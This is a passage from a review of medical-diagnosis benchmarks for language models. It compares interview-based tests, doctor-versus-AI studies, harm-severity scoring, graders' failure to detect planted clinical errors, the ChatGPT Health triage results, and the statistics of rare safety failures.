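The two benchmarks use the term "single-turn" for different things.

| | MedRoundsQA | KlinikeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn version | The whole case record except the diagnosis | Intake information, such as the complaint, history, medicines and allergies |
| What an interview can add | Nothing beyond the record | Examination findings and test results |
| How the system gets facts | A chart note and questions | A briefing, questions and software tools |
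| How it gives the diagnosis | One line of text | A command to the software |

In MedRoundsQA, the single-turn score is close to a ceiling. A perfect interviewer would recover the whole record and match that score, and one who missed a useful fact would probably score lower. In KlinikeBench, a good interviewer can beat the single-turn score by ordering a test. For example, the headache patient's intake information would not include her raised blood marker for inflammation, but a system could order that test during the interview. Fang and colleagues call the single-turn version a "complete chart" in their summary, which obscures this difference.

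Newer models alone do not explain the disagreement. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, gained slightly from conversation in KlinikeBench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, lost more than half its accuracy. GPT-4o was tested on both benchmarks and correctly diagnosed 31.6% of the MedRoundsQA patients in interviews, compared with 66.4% of the KlinikeBench patients. These percentages are not on the same scale because the cases, the available tests and the rules for accepting a diagnosis differ, but they show how strongly a score depends on the benchmark.

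Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 diagnose far more of the KlinikeBench patients correctly, but MedRoundsQA did not test any models of that generation. Current models may lose much less accuracy in its interviews than GPT-4o did, but no published result shows this.

A benchmark could separate these effects by running each case in three versions: the intake information alone, the full record with all test results, and an interview in which the model can request tests. Comparing the interview score with the intake score would show how much the model gained by investigating, and comparing it with the full-record score would show how much the model lost by having to find the facts itself.

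### Answering too soon

A doctor or model answers prematurely by making a diagnosis before having enough facts to support it. In an ordinary interview, this is hard to distinguish from poor questioning, because an interviewer who stops early also learns less. MINT, the test described in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, separates the two by showing the model each of 1,035 written cases piece by piece, so it never has to ask for information.

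In one condition, the model sees the question and the answer options first. It is told to wait until it has enough information to answer, and it can change its answer as more pieces of information arrive. In the other condition, it gets the same pieces in the same order but sees the question last. Comparing the two shows how much worse the model does when it can answer early. The results for the 600 MedQA cases include the following.

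| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy when they received the facts gradually. GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% when it read the whole case at once and 95.0% when the question came after all the facts. Its first answers were much less accurate because it gave them too early, more than half of them in the first two turns. The most extreme case was Med42-v2-70B, a medical model that answered 99.9% of the time after seeing only the question and options, with no information about the patient.

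Models that waited longer before answering lost less accuracy. In cases with nine turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average, and its first answers were 6.4 points less accurate than its answers to the full case. GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and lost 15.7 points, while Med42-v2-70B first answered at turn 1 and lost 50 points.

A model can also fail a patient by not giving a diagnosis once the evidence is complete, and these accuracy figures leave out such failures. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the question first, it never answered in 21.7% of the MedQA cases, even after it had all the evidence, so its 93.2% accuracy must apply only to the cases it answered. Across all 600 cases, it correctly diagnosed about 73%, compared with 94% for GPT-5-mini.

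### Failing to revise

An early answer does less damage if the model changes it when new evidence arrives. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini changed 20.0% of its answers from wrong to right and only 1.7% from right to wrong. Most changes should be improvements, because the final answer rests on more evidence than the first. This explains much of the pattern more simply than the paper's explanation, which is that the model can correct itself.

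Weaker models were less able to recover. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed only 8.4% of its answers and finished at 32.4%, compared with 57.0% when the question came last. Med42-v2-70B changed more than half of its answers but still finished about 11 points below its score with the question last. Answering early seems to have interfered with both models' use of later evidence.

For judging how a model would perform in a real interview, its first answer in MINT usually matters more than its final one, because MINT keeps supplying facts after the model commits, whereas an interviewer who announces a diagnosis normally stops asking questions. However, MINT shows the model a list of possible answers from the start, which may lead it to guess more than it would in an open conversation.

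Laboratory results can prompt a model to answer early. MINT moved the same results to different points in ten-turn cases and recorded how often GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately afterwards. It did so in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. Part of this fall is unavoidable, since the model had usually answered before turn 10. The percentages also suggest a sample of only about 36 cases. Even so, the model answered much earlier than usual when the results came at turn 2.

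Early test results did the most harm in fields such as dermatology and neurology, where diagnosis depends less on laboratory tests. A test result looks like firm evidence even when the patient's history would be more informative. Benchmarks that put findings in an opening chart note, such as MedRoundsQA, could therefore encourage a model to stop asking questions.

### Microsoft's test against doctors

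Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) lets a system order tests as well as ask questions, and compares the system's results with doctors' results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which was built from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chose these cases because they were difficult and instructive.

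The system starts with a summary of the case in two or three sentences. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it specifically. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language rather than playing a patient, so the system never has to interpret a vague description or put anyone at ease.

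If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. In early trials it had replied "Not Available", from which doctors and models could infer that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly problematic, but none of the eight gave away the diagnosis. An LLM judge scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Other software estimates the cost of the tests from an American hospital price list and adds $300 for each visit.

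For the comparison, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain used the same text interface. They had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources, partly because the original cases are online. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for AI systems cover all 304.

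| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's method for organising a model's work, has one model play a panel of five doctors. The first ranks the likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to wasteful spending and the fifth checks for errors. With o3, the method reduced spending far more than it improved accuracy.

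In one case, a question replaced expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests at a total cost of $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed this, and the total cost was $795.

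### The 2026 version

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, used newer models and tested the doctors more fairly by letting them consult textbooks and search the web. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with these references, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Doctors without references scored 22%, according to a Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). Access to references therefore reduced the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47.

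The new version also includes cases from American emergency departments, taken from the MIMIC collection. On these cases, which are closer to everyday hospital work, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The 33-point lead was again smaller. The project page, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the MIMIC cases as similar in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write after investigating the patient.

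IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) attributes much of the progress to better underlying models and reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. Most of the 56 test cases in the 2025 study appeared after the training cutoffs of the models tested, but newer models may have been trained on them.

### Why doctors won one comparison and lost the other

In MedRoundsQA, three resident physicians each interviewed the simulated patient in 60 cases and averaged 48% correct, compared with 27% for five models. The models scored about as well on these cases as on the whole benchmark, except HuatuoGPT, which did worse, although Mohamed and colleagues describe the cases as difficult. The five models did not include Kimi K2.5, the best model in the main test.

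GPT-4o was more than twice as accurate as the doctors in Microsoft's 2025 test, but in MedRoundsQA it scored 28%, 20 percentage points below the residents. Its medical knowledge was presumably similar in both studies.

Several differences probably favoured GPT-4o in Microsoft's test. The journal cases often involve rare diseases, and a model's training text describes far more of these than a general practitioner will ever see. The gatekeeper supplied facts in medical language, while the MedRoundsQA patient spoke as a layperson. The model could also order tests to make up for questions it had not asked. Microsoft's judge accepted a diagnosis with a minor omission, whereas the MedRoundsQA judge rejected hedged answers, which were GPT-4o's most common fault. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

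### What a fair comparison with doctors needs

Doctors in these tests need access to the help they use at work. The 14-point gain from reference material in Microsoft's study shows how much a ban on such help can lower their scores. The ban was reasonable because a search could have turned up the published case. Using unpublished cases would solve this problem for both doctors and models.

The choice of doctors also affects what the comparison can show. A general practitioner who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist and is not expected to name the exact type. Microsoft's test gives no credit for a referral, and no specialists took part. Researchers would have to compare a system with generalists who can refer patients to specialists to find out whether it could replace the usual route to a diagnosis. A comparison with generalists alone is reasonable if the question is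 whether the system could help a remote clinic with no specialists.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a 2026 study of MIRA, used a wider range of doctors. Four were board-certified hospital physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other six ranged from a newly licensed doctor to a cancer and blood specialist with 15 years' experience. All ten worked on the cases under the same conditions as MIRA. Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026) reports that MIRA and Google's AMIE each performed at least as well as physicians.

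Identical test conditions can still favour the model, because most doctors are used to seeing and hearing the patient rather than typing questions into a text box. In Microsoft's 2025 study, doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The cases had challenged hospital experts, but no patient's care depended on the result. Practice sessions and payment for accuracy would help show whether the doctors were doing their best.

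Test cases should include people with minor illnesses or nothing wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the journal cases contain no such patients, so the 2025 test cannot measure false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 people with a new headache have a dangerous condition. A system that recognises all ten but also sends a fifth of the others to hospital would cause 198 unnecessary visits, yet it would get a perfect score on a benchmark containing only the ten serious cases.

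Studies should hide from graders whether a person or a model gave each diagnosis, and should report how much the doctors' scores vary. The best doctor in Microsoft's 2025 study solved 41% of cases, about twice the doctors' average. In MedRoundsQA the three residents solved 45%, 48% and 52%, but with only 60 cases each score has a margin of error of about 12 points. Three residents are also too few to represent doctors in general.

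## Clinical errors and whether the scores register them

The scores described so far mostly count what a system got right. To judge safety, researchers also need to know what its mistakes could do to a patient, and whether those mistakes lower the score.

### What an error does to the patient

| Error | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or wrong diagnosis | Telling the headache patient she has a tension headache | Her arteritis goes untreated |
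| Under-triage | Naming the right disease but suggesting an appointment next week | She goes blind while waiting |
| Over-triage | Sending a student with a tension headache to hospital | Needless tests, and a longer queue for others |
| Missed contraindication | Adding ibuprofen to high-dose steroids | A bleeding stomach ulcer |
| Wrong dose or threshold | Advising 5 mg of a steroid instead of 50 mg | Too little to protect her sight |
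| Omitted step | Not warning her against stopping the steroids suddenly | Her body can't replace the missing hormone in time |
| False confidence | Saying that her headache is definitely harmless | She ignores the next warning sign |

One omission can lead to several of these errors. A system that never asks about the patient's jaw may name the wrong disease and then advise her to wait. Counting each step as a separate error would exaggerate the problem.

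### Why likelihood and severity need separate figures

Suppose two systems each advise 1,000 patients. The first sends 50 people with minor illnesses to a doctor they don't need to see. The second tells ten people with meningitis to stay at home. The second system has the higher accuracy, 99% compared with 95%, but is far more dangerous.

An average treats every error as equally bad, so a rare serious error barely changes it. Multiplying each error's likelihood by its severity helps, but enough trivial errors can still add up to as much as one death. A safety report therefore needs to give the rate of errors at each level of severity.

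One severity scale comes from NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). Three doctors rate each action a system might recommend for a patient, from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed). The scale combines an established method for judging whether a treatment is appropriate with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm.

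| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Neither | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rate it so. Otherwise it drops to the next level down.

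Suppose the headache patient needs urgent steroids (rated 9), a same-day eye assessment (9), a blood test (8) and information about her disease (7). A system that leaves out only the steroids has covered three of the four actions, or 75%. With the weights, it has covered 33 of 57 points, or 58%. A system that leaves out only the information has covered 98% of the points.

Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. No patient data show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. The weighted score is reasonable for comparing models, but the share of cases with a severe error is more informative about safety.

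Written definitions matter even more when language models do the grading. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a comparison in which each model was consistent with itself, but the models had no common standard. Their absolute scores agreed at only 0.042, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Planting errors in answers

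In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether a harmful error lowers an answer's score. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, then made copies of the answers, planting one error in each. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, they changed the advice to use a painkiller "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen" to "like aspirin", which can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children.

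The procedure had four steps:

1. **Choosing the error.** Two models decided which of 13 error types could fit the answer. A dose error, for instance, needs an answer that mentions a drug. Both models had to agree.
2. **Planting it.** A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the edit without reference to the rubric.
3. **Checking it.** Software limited the size of the edit. An LLM judge then confirmed that the error was of the intended type, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. A failed edit got one more attempt.
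4. **Grading both versions.** Each benchmark's usual grader scored the original and the altered answer separately against the same rubric.

Each of 117 HealthBench pairs was checked by two of the study's 12 clinical reviewers. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

The most common result was no change in the score.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher | Discrimination |
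|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The last column is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A perfect rubric would get 1, and random scoring would get 0.5. HealthBench Professional, which has short rubrics, did barely better than chance.

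Inconsistent grading probably explains many of the cases in which the altered answer scored higher. When GPT-4.1 graded the same HealthBench pairs again, the outcome changed for 13% of them.

### Which errors the rubrics catch

The next table compares the reviewers' opinions with the HealthBench scores. The last column gives the share of questions that had no question-specific criterion about the content the error changed.

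| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Discrimination | Questions with no relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage | 72% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omitted step | 94% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 0.552 | 64% |
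| Wrong dose | 100% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 0.516 | 95% |
| Failure to seek information | 56% | 0.335 | 33% |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold thought it could change the patient's care, yet the rubrics detected these errors hardly better than chance. A doctor writing a rubric can foresee that a patient with chest pain needs urgent care and write a criterion for it, but she can't list every wrong number a model might give.

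An earlier experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of correct and false answers from another dataset, with detailed rubrics. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, discrimination on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Having more criteria did not help by itself. On HealthBench, longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria often favoured the altered answer.

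A better grader helps with some errors. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, discrimination was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rose from 0.512 to 0.780 for unsupported extra diagnoses but stayed at about 0.54 for wrong thresholds.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of errors. Fabricated evidence accounts for 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, and reviewers were evenly split on whether it could matter. Excluding these pairs raises discrimination only to about 0.62, so they do not explain the poor result.

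Because the errors were planted, these figures do not show how often models make such mistakes on their own or how well rubrics detect them when they do. The original answers may also contain errors, since nobody verified them. The graders saw single replies, not whole interviews. In an interview, a patient might question an unusual dose, or an early mistake might distort everything that follows.

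Failure to seek information is the error most relevant to diagnostic dialogue, but the HealthBench figure for it is based on only six pairs, so it means little. LiveMedBench had 64 such pairs, and its discrimination of 0.555 could be due to chance.

### Two attempted repairs and their false alarms

Farrow and colleagues first tried adding a criterion for each type of error, such as whether the answer cites a fictional study. The new criteria caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. They caught only 30.8% of wrong doses, 16.7% of wrong thresholds and 2.2% of omitted steps.

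The result for fabricated evidence was misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still marked 29 of the answers as fabricated. Its stated reason was sometimes that a study from 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight of ten answers that cited older, real studies. The criterion for failing to seek information was no more useful, because about 45% of the unaltered answers triggered it.

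The second repair was to check facts on the web. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched for each one and judged whether the results supported it. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. The system extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and judged 87.5% of those claims unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors.

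But the check also flagged the original text as unsupported in 55.3% of the pairs, though some of those flags may have been correct. A team using it would still have to investigate more than half of the unaltered answers, so it is better suited to selecting passages for a doctor to review than to producing a score.

### Measuring potential harm with NOHARM

NOHARM focuses on the harm that a recommendation could cause. Wu and colleagues took 100 cases from Stanford's electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice, and altered details to protect patients' privacy. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case. Physicians merged the suggestions into 4,249 actions, which doctors then rated on the scale described above.

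The tested model reads the case and writes its advice. An automatic grader matches the advice to the rated actions, and agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other (kappa 0.80 and 0.78). Each case has ten variants with added or changed details that should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

Wu and colleagues first published the benchmark in December 2025 and tested newer systems in 2026. Their main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates.

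For comparison, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system was therefore safer than inaction, but the worst system still had the potential for severe harm in about two-thirds as many cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because an incomplete plan can look as convincing as a complete one. The example that Wu and colleagues print is instead an error of commission. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs.

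The harm rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. The grader often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model may have left to the doctor. The cases were complicated but mostly not urgent. Each system received the case in one message, so NOHARM doesn't measure whether a system would have asked the right questions.

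Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But doctors who used AI still scored lower than many of the systems working alone. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out the AI's good suggestions. The study measured rubric scores, so it can't show whether any patient would have done better.

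### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that advises the public on symptoms, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 versions, or 960 responses.

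ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Half the cases had a single correct level.

It under-triaged the emergencies in that half in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). It also over-triaged conditions that needed only home care in 83 of 128 responses, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. In a separate test of stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses.

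The 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In one, the system identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of breathing trouble, then argued that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Reassurance from friends or family also affected the advice. When two levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such reassurance and 3.3% of those without it. Nearly all the shifts stayed within the acceptable range.

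The most troubling result concerned a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood results. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 cases of suicidal thoughts. The article includes no response from OpenAI, but it cites an earlier company post acknowledging that how its models behave in mental health conversations needs particular attention.

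### How the answer format changes the failure rate

In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls the emergency result a clear risk to patients. He directs a research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, and co-authored NOHARM. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the failure rate comes from the test's format. The original prompt required the system to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

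Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered one variant of each of the 60 cases, in four formats. ChatGPT Health itself was not among them. The results for the four emergency cases were as follows.

| Question | Answer | Scored as under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
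| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 20.8% |

The 50% includes answers that advised same-day care rather than a two-day wait. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to test her blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or she could not test. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the LLM judges scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

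In a separate asthma test, requiring models to answer with a letter had the opposite effect. Three of the five models always sent the patient to an emergency department when they answered in free text, but chose the letter for emergency care in at most six of 25 attempts.

A physician who co-wrote the paper judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, and did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient. The check was small, but it shows that part of the measured failure is disagreement between doctors about the right answer.

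The replication makes 51.6% unreliable as a general rate of missed emergencies, but it doesn't rule out a safety problem in ChatGPT Health, which did give its own answers under the original conditions. It also doesn't address the crisis banner. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing models by letting them ask questions and receive scripted answers before their advice is scored. A diagnostic-dialogue benchmark could serve as this test if it scored urgency as well as diagnosis and had a separate level for same-day care.

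### What zero failures can prove

Severe errors should be rare, so a short test may contain none even if the system is unsafe. If a system fails each case independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

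The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 254 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/254, or about 1.2%. At that rate, a system used by a million patients would fail about 12,000 of them.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Kozlova and colleagues report that, on the 254 cases in Doctorina MedBench, Doctorina handled critical conditions correctly in 99.61% of cases and GPT-5 in 98.82%, which correspond to one failure and three failures. They give no statistical test, but exact binomial intervals are easy to calculate.

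| System | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 1 of 254 | 0.4% | 0.01–2.2% |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 254 | 1.2% | 0.2–3.4% |

Both systems were tested on the same cases, so only cases that one passed and the other failed can show a difference in safety. There are at most four of these. With four, a split of three to one or wider would occur 62.5% of the time even if the systems were equally safe. A test would need roughly 2,000 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 0.4% and 1.2%.

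The seven unfinished cases could reverse which system had more safety failures. If each counted as a failure for the system that did not finish it, and the other system passed it, Doctorina would have seven failures and GPT-5 four.

The number of cases can also be misleading, because a system can miss an emergency only in a case that contains one, and Doctorina MedBench did not require every case to contain one. If 50 of the 254 cases were emergencies, a system that missed none of them could still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. GPT-5 had a near-perfect record while asking almost no questions, which suggests that few cases contained a danger that only questioning would reveal.

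Separate figures for high-risk cases avoid this problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports them for questions about breathing problems. Among each model's 50 responses to high-risk questions, severe under-triage occurred in one from ChatGPT-5.5, three from Gemini 3.5 Flash and five from Grok 4.1. The intervals are wide (0.05–10.6% for ChatGPT-5.5 and 3.3–21.8% for Grok 4.1), so the test does not show which model is safest in high-risk cases.

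Repeating a case adds less information than writing a new one. The 64 emergency responses from ChatGPT Health came from four written cases, so they provide much less evidence than 64 different emergencies would. For $n$ responses in groups of $m$ similar ones, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks in groups of 11, and Wu and colleagues report values of $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.85. Its tasks are therefore worth about 116 to 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this by calculating their intervals from whole cases. A developer who wants to rule out a 1% rate of missed emergencies would need about 300 separate emergencies, with no failures in any of them.

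## From test results to safety with real patients

When a developer concludes from a high benchmark score that a system is safe for patients, they are making five assumptions, any one of which can be false even if the others are true.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the headache case |
|---|---|
| The test cases resemble those in practice | The benchmark contains no harmless headaches, so nobody notices that the system sends all of them to hospital |
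| Simulated patients behave like real ones | A real patient says that eating is no trouble, because she has switched to soup |
| The score tracks harm | The system gets full marks for naming giant cell arteritis but tells her to book a routine appointment |
| Patients get the system that the developer tested | The company switches to a cheaper model, which no longer asks about eyesight |
| People act well on what the system tells them | She reads "arteritis" in a list of five conditions and decides that she has a migraine |

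If each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 59% ($0.9^5$). Good evidence for one assumption is therefore not enough. Studies with real people can test several at once.

### People who ask a chatbot for help

The largest gap between a model's knowledge and its usefulness appears in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from the University of Oxford published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

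Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-level scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would, and most searched the web or relied on what they knew. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

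| A relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it read the scenario itself | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that roughly 45% of the control group named one. The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of action, and all of them were wrong more often than right. Even when the models read the full scenario on their own, they chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases.

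The table shows two separate drops. The first, from about 95% to 69%, happens during the conversation, and a diagnostic-dialogue benchmark can measure something like it. The second, from 69% to about a third, is larger and happens after the model has mentioned a relevant condition, so a benchmark that ends with the model's diagnosis can't measure it.

Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. This is a problem for benchmarks that give credit when the right disease appears anywhere in the differential diagnosis, because a doctor can use that list to plan tests, but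 a patient at home has to guess which condition applies to her.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to see what went wrong earlier in the conversation. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the model answered the question instead of taking a history. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

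None of the participants was ill, which could have affected the result in either direction. A frightened patient has more reason to read the advice carefully, but has no written description of her symptoms to copy from. The scenarios also covered common conditions that people may recognise without help, so a chatbot might help more when the disease is rare.

### Simulated users in the same experiment

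Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the participants. The simulated user received the scenario and the same two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots, and answered them. They ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, almost twice the rate for people. They chose the right action in 57.3% of cases, while people did so in about 43%. The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not correct them.

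For each chatbot, the researchers plotted real users' accuracy on the ten scenarios against simulated users' accuracy and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that real users did 10 percentage points better wherever simulated users did 10 points better. A slope of 0 would mean that simulated users' accuracy did not help predict real users' accuracy.

| Chatbot | Slope for choice of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
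|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins of error are wide because each line is based on ten scenarios, and chance variation in the simulated scores would flatten the lines somewhat. Even so, every slope is clearly below 1.

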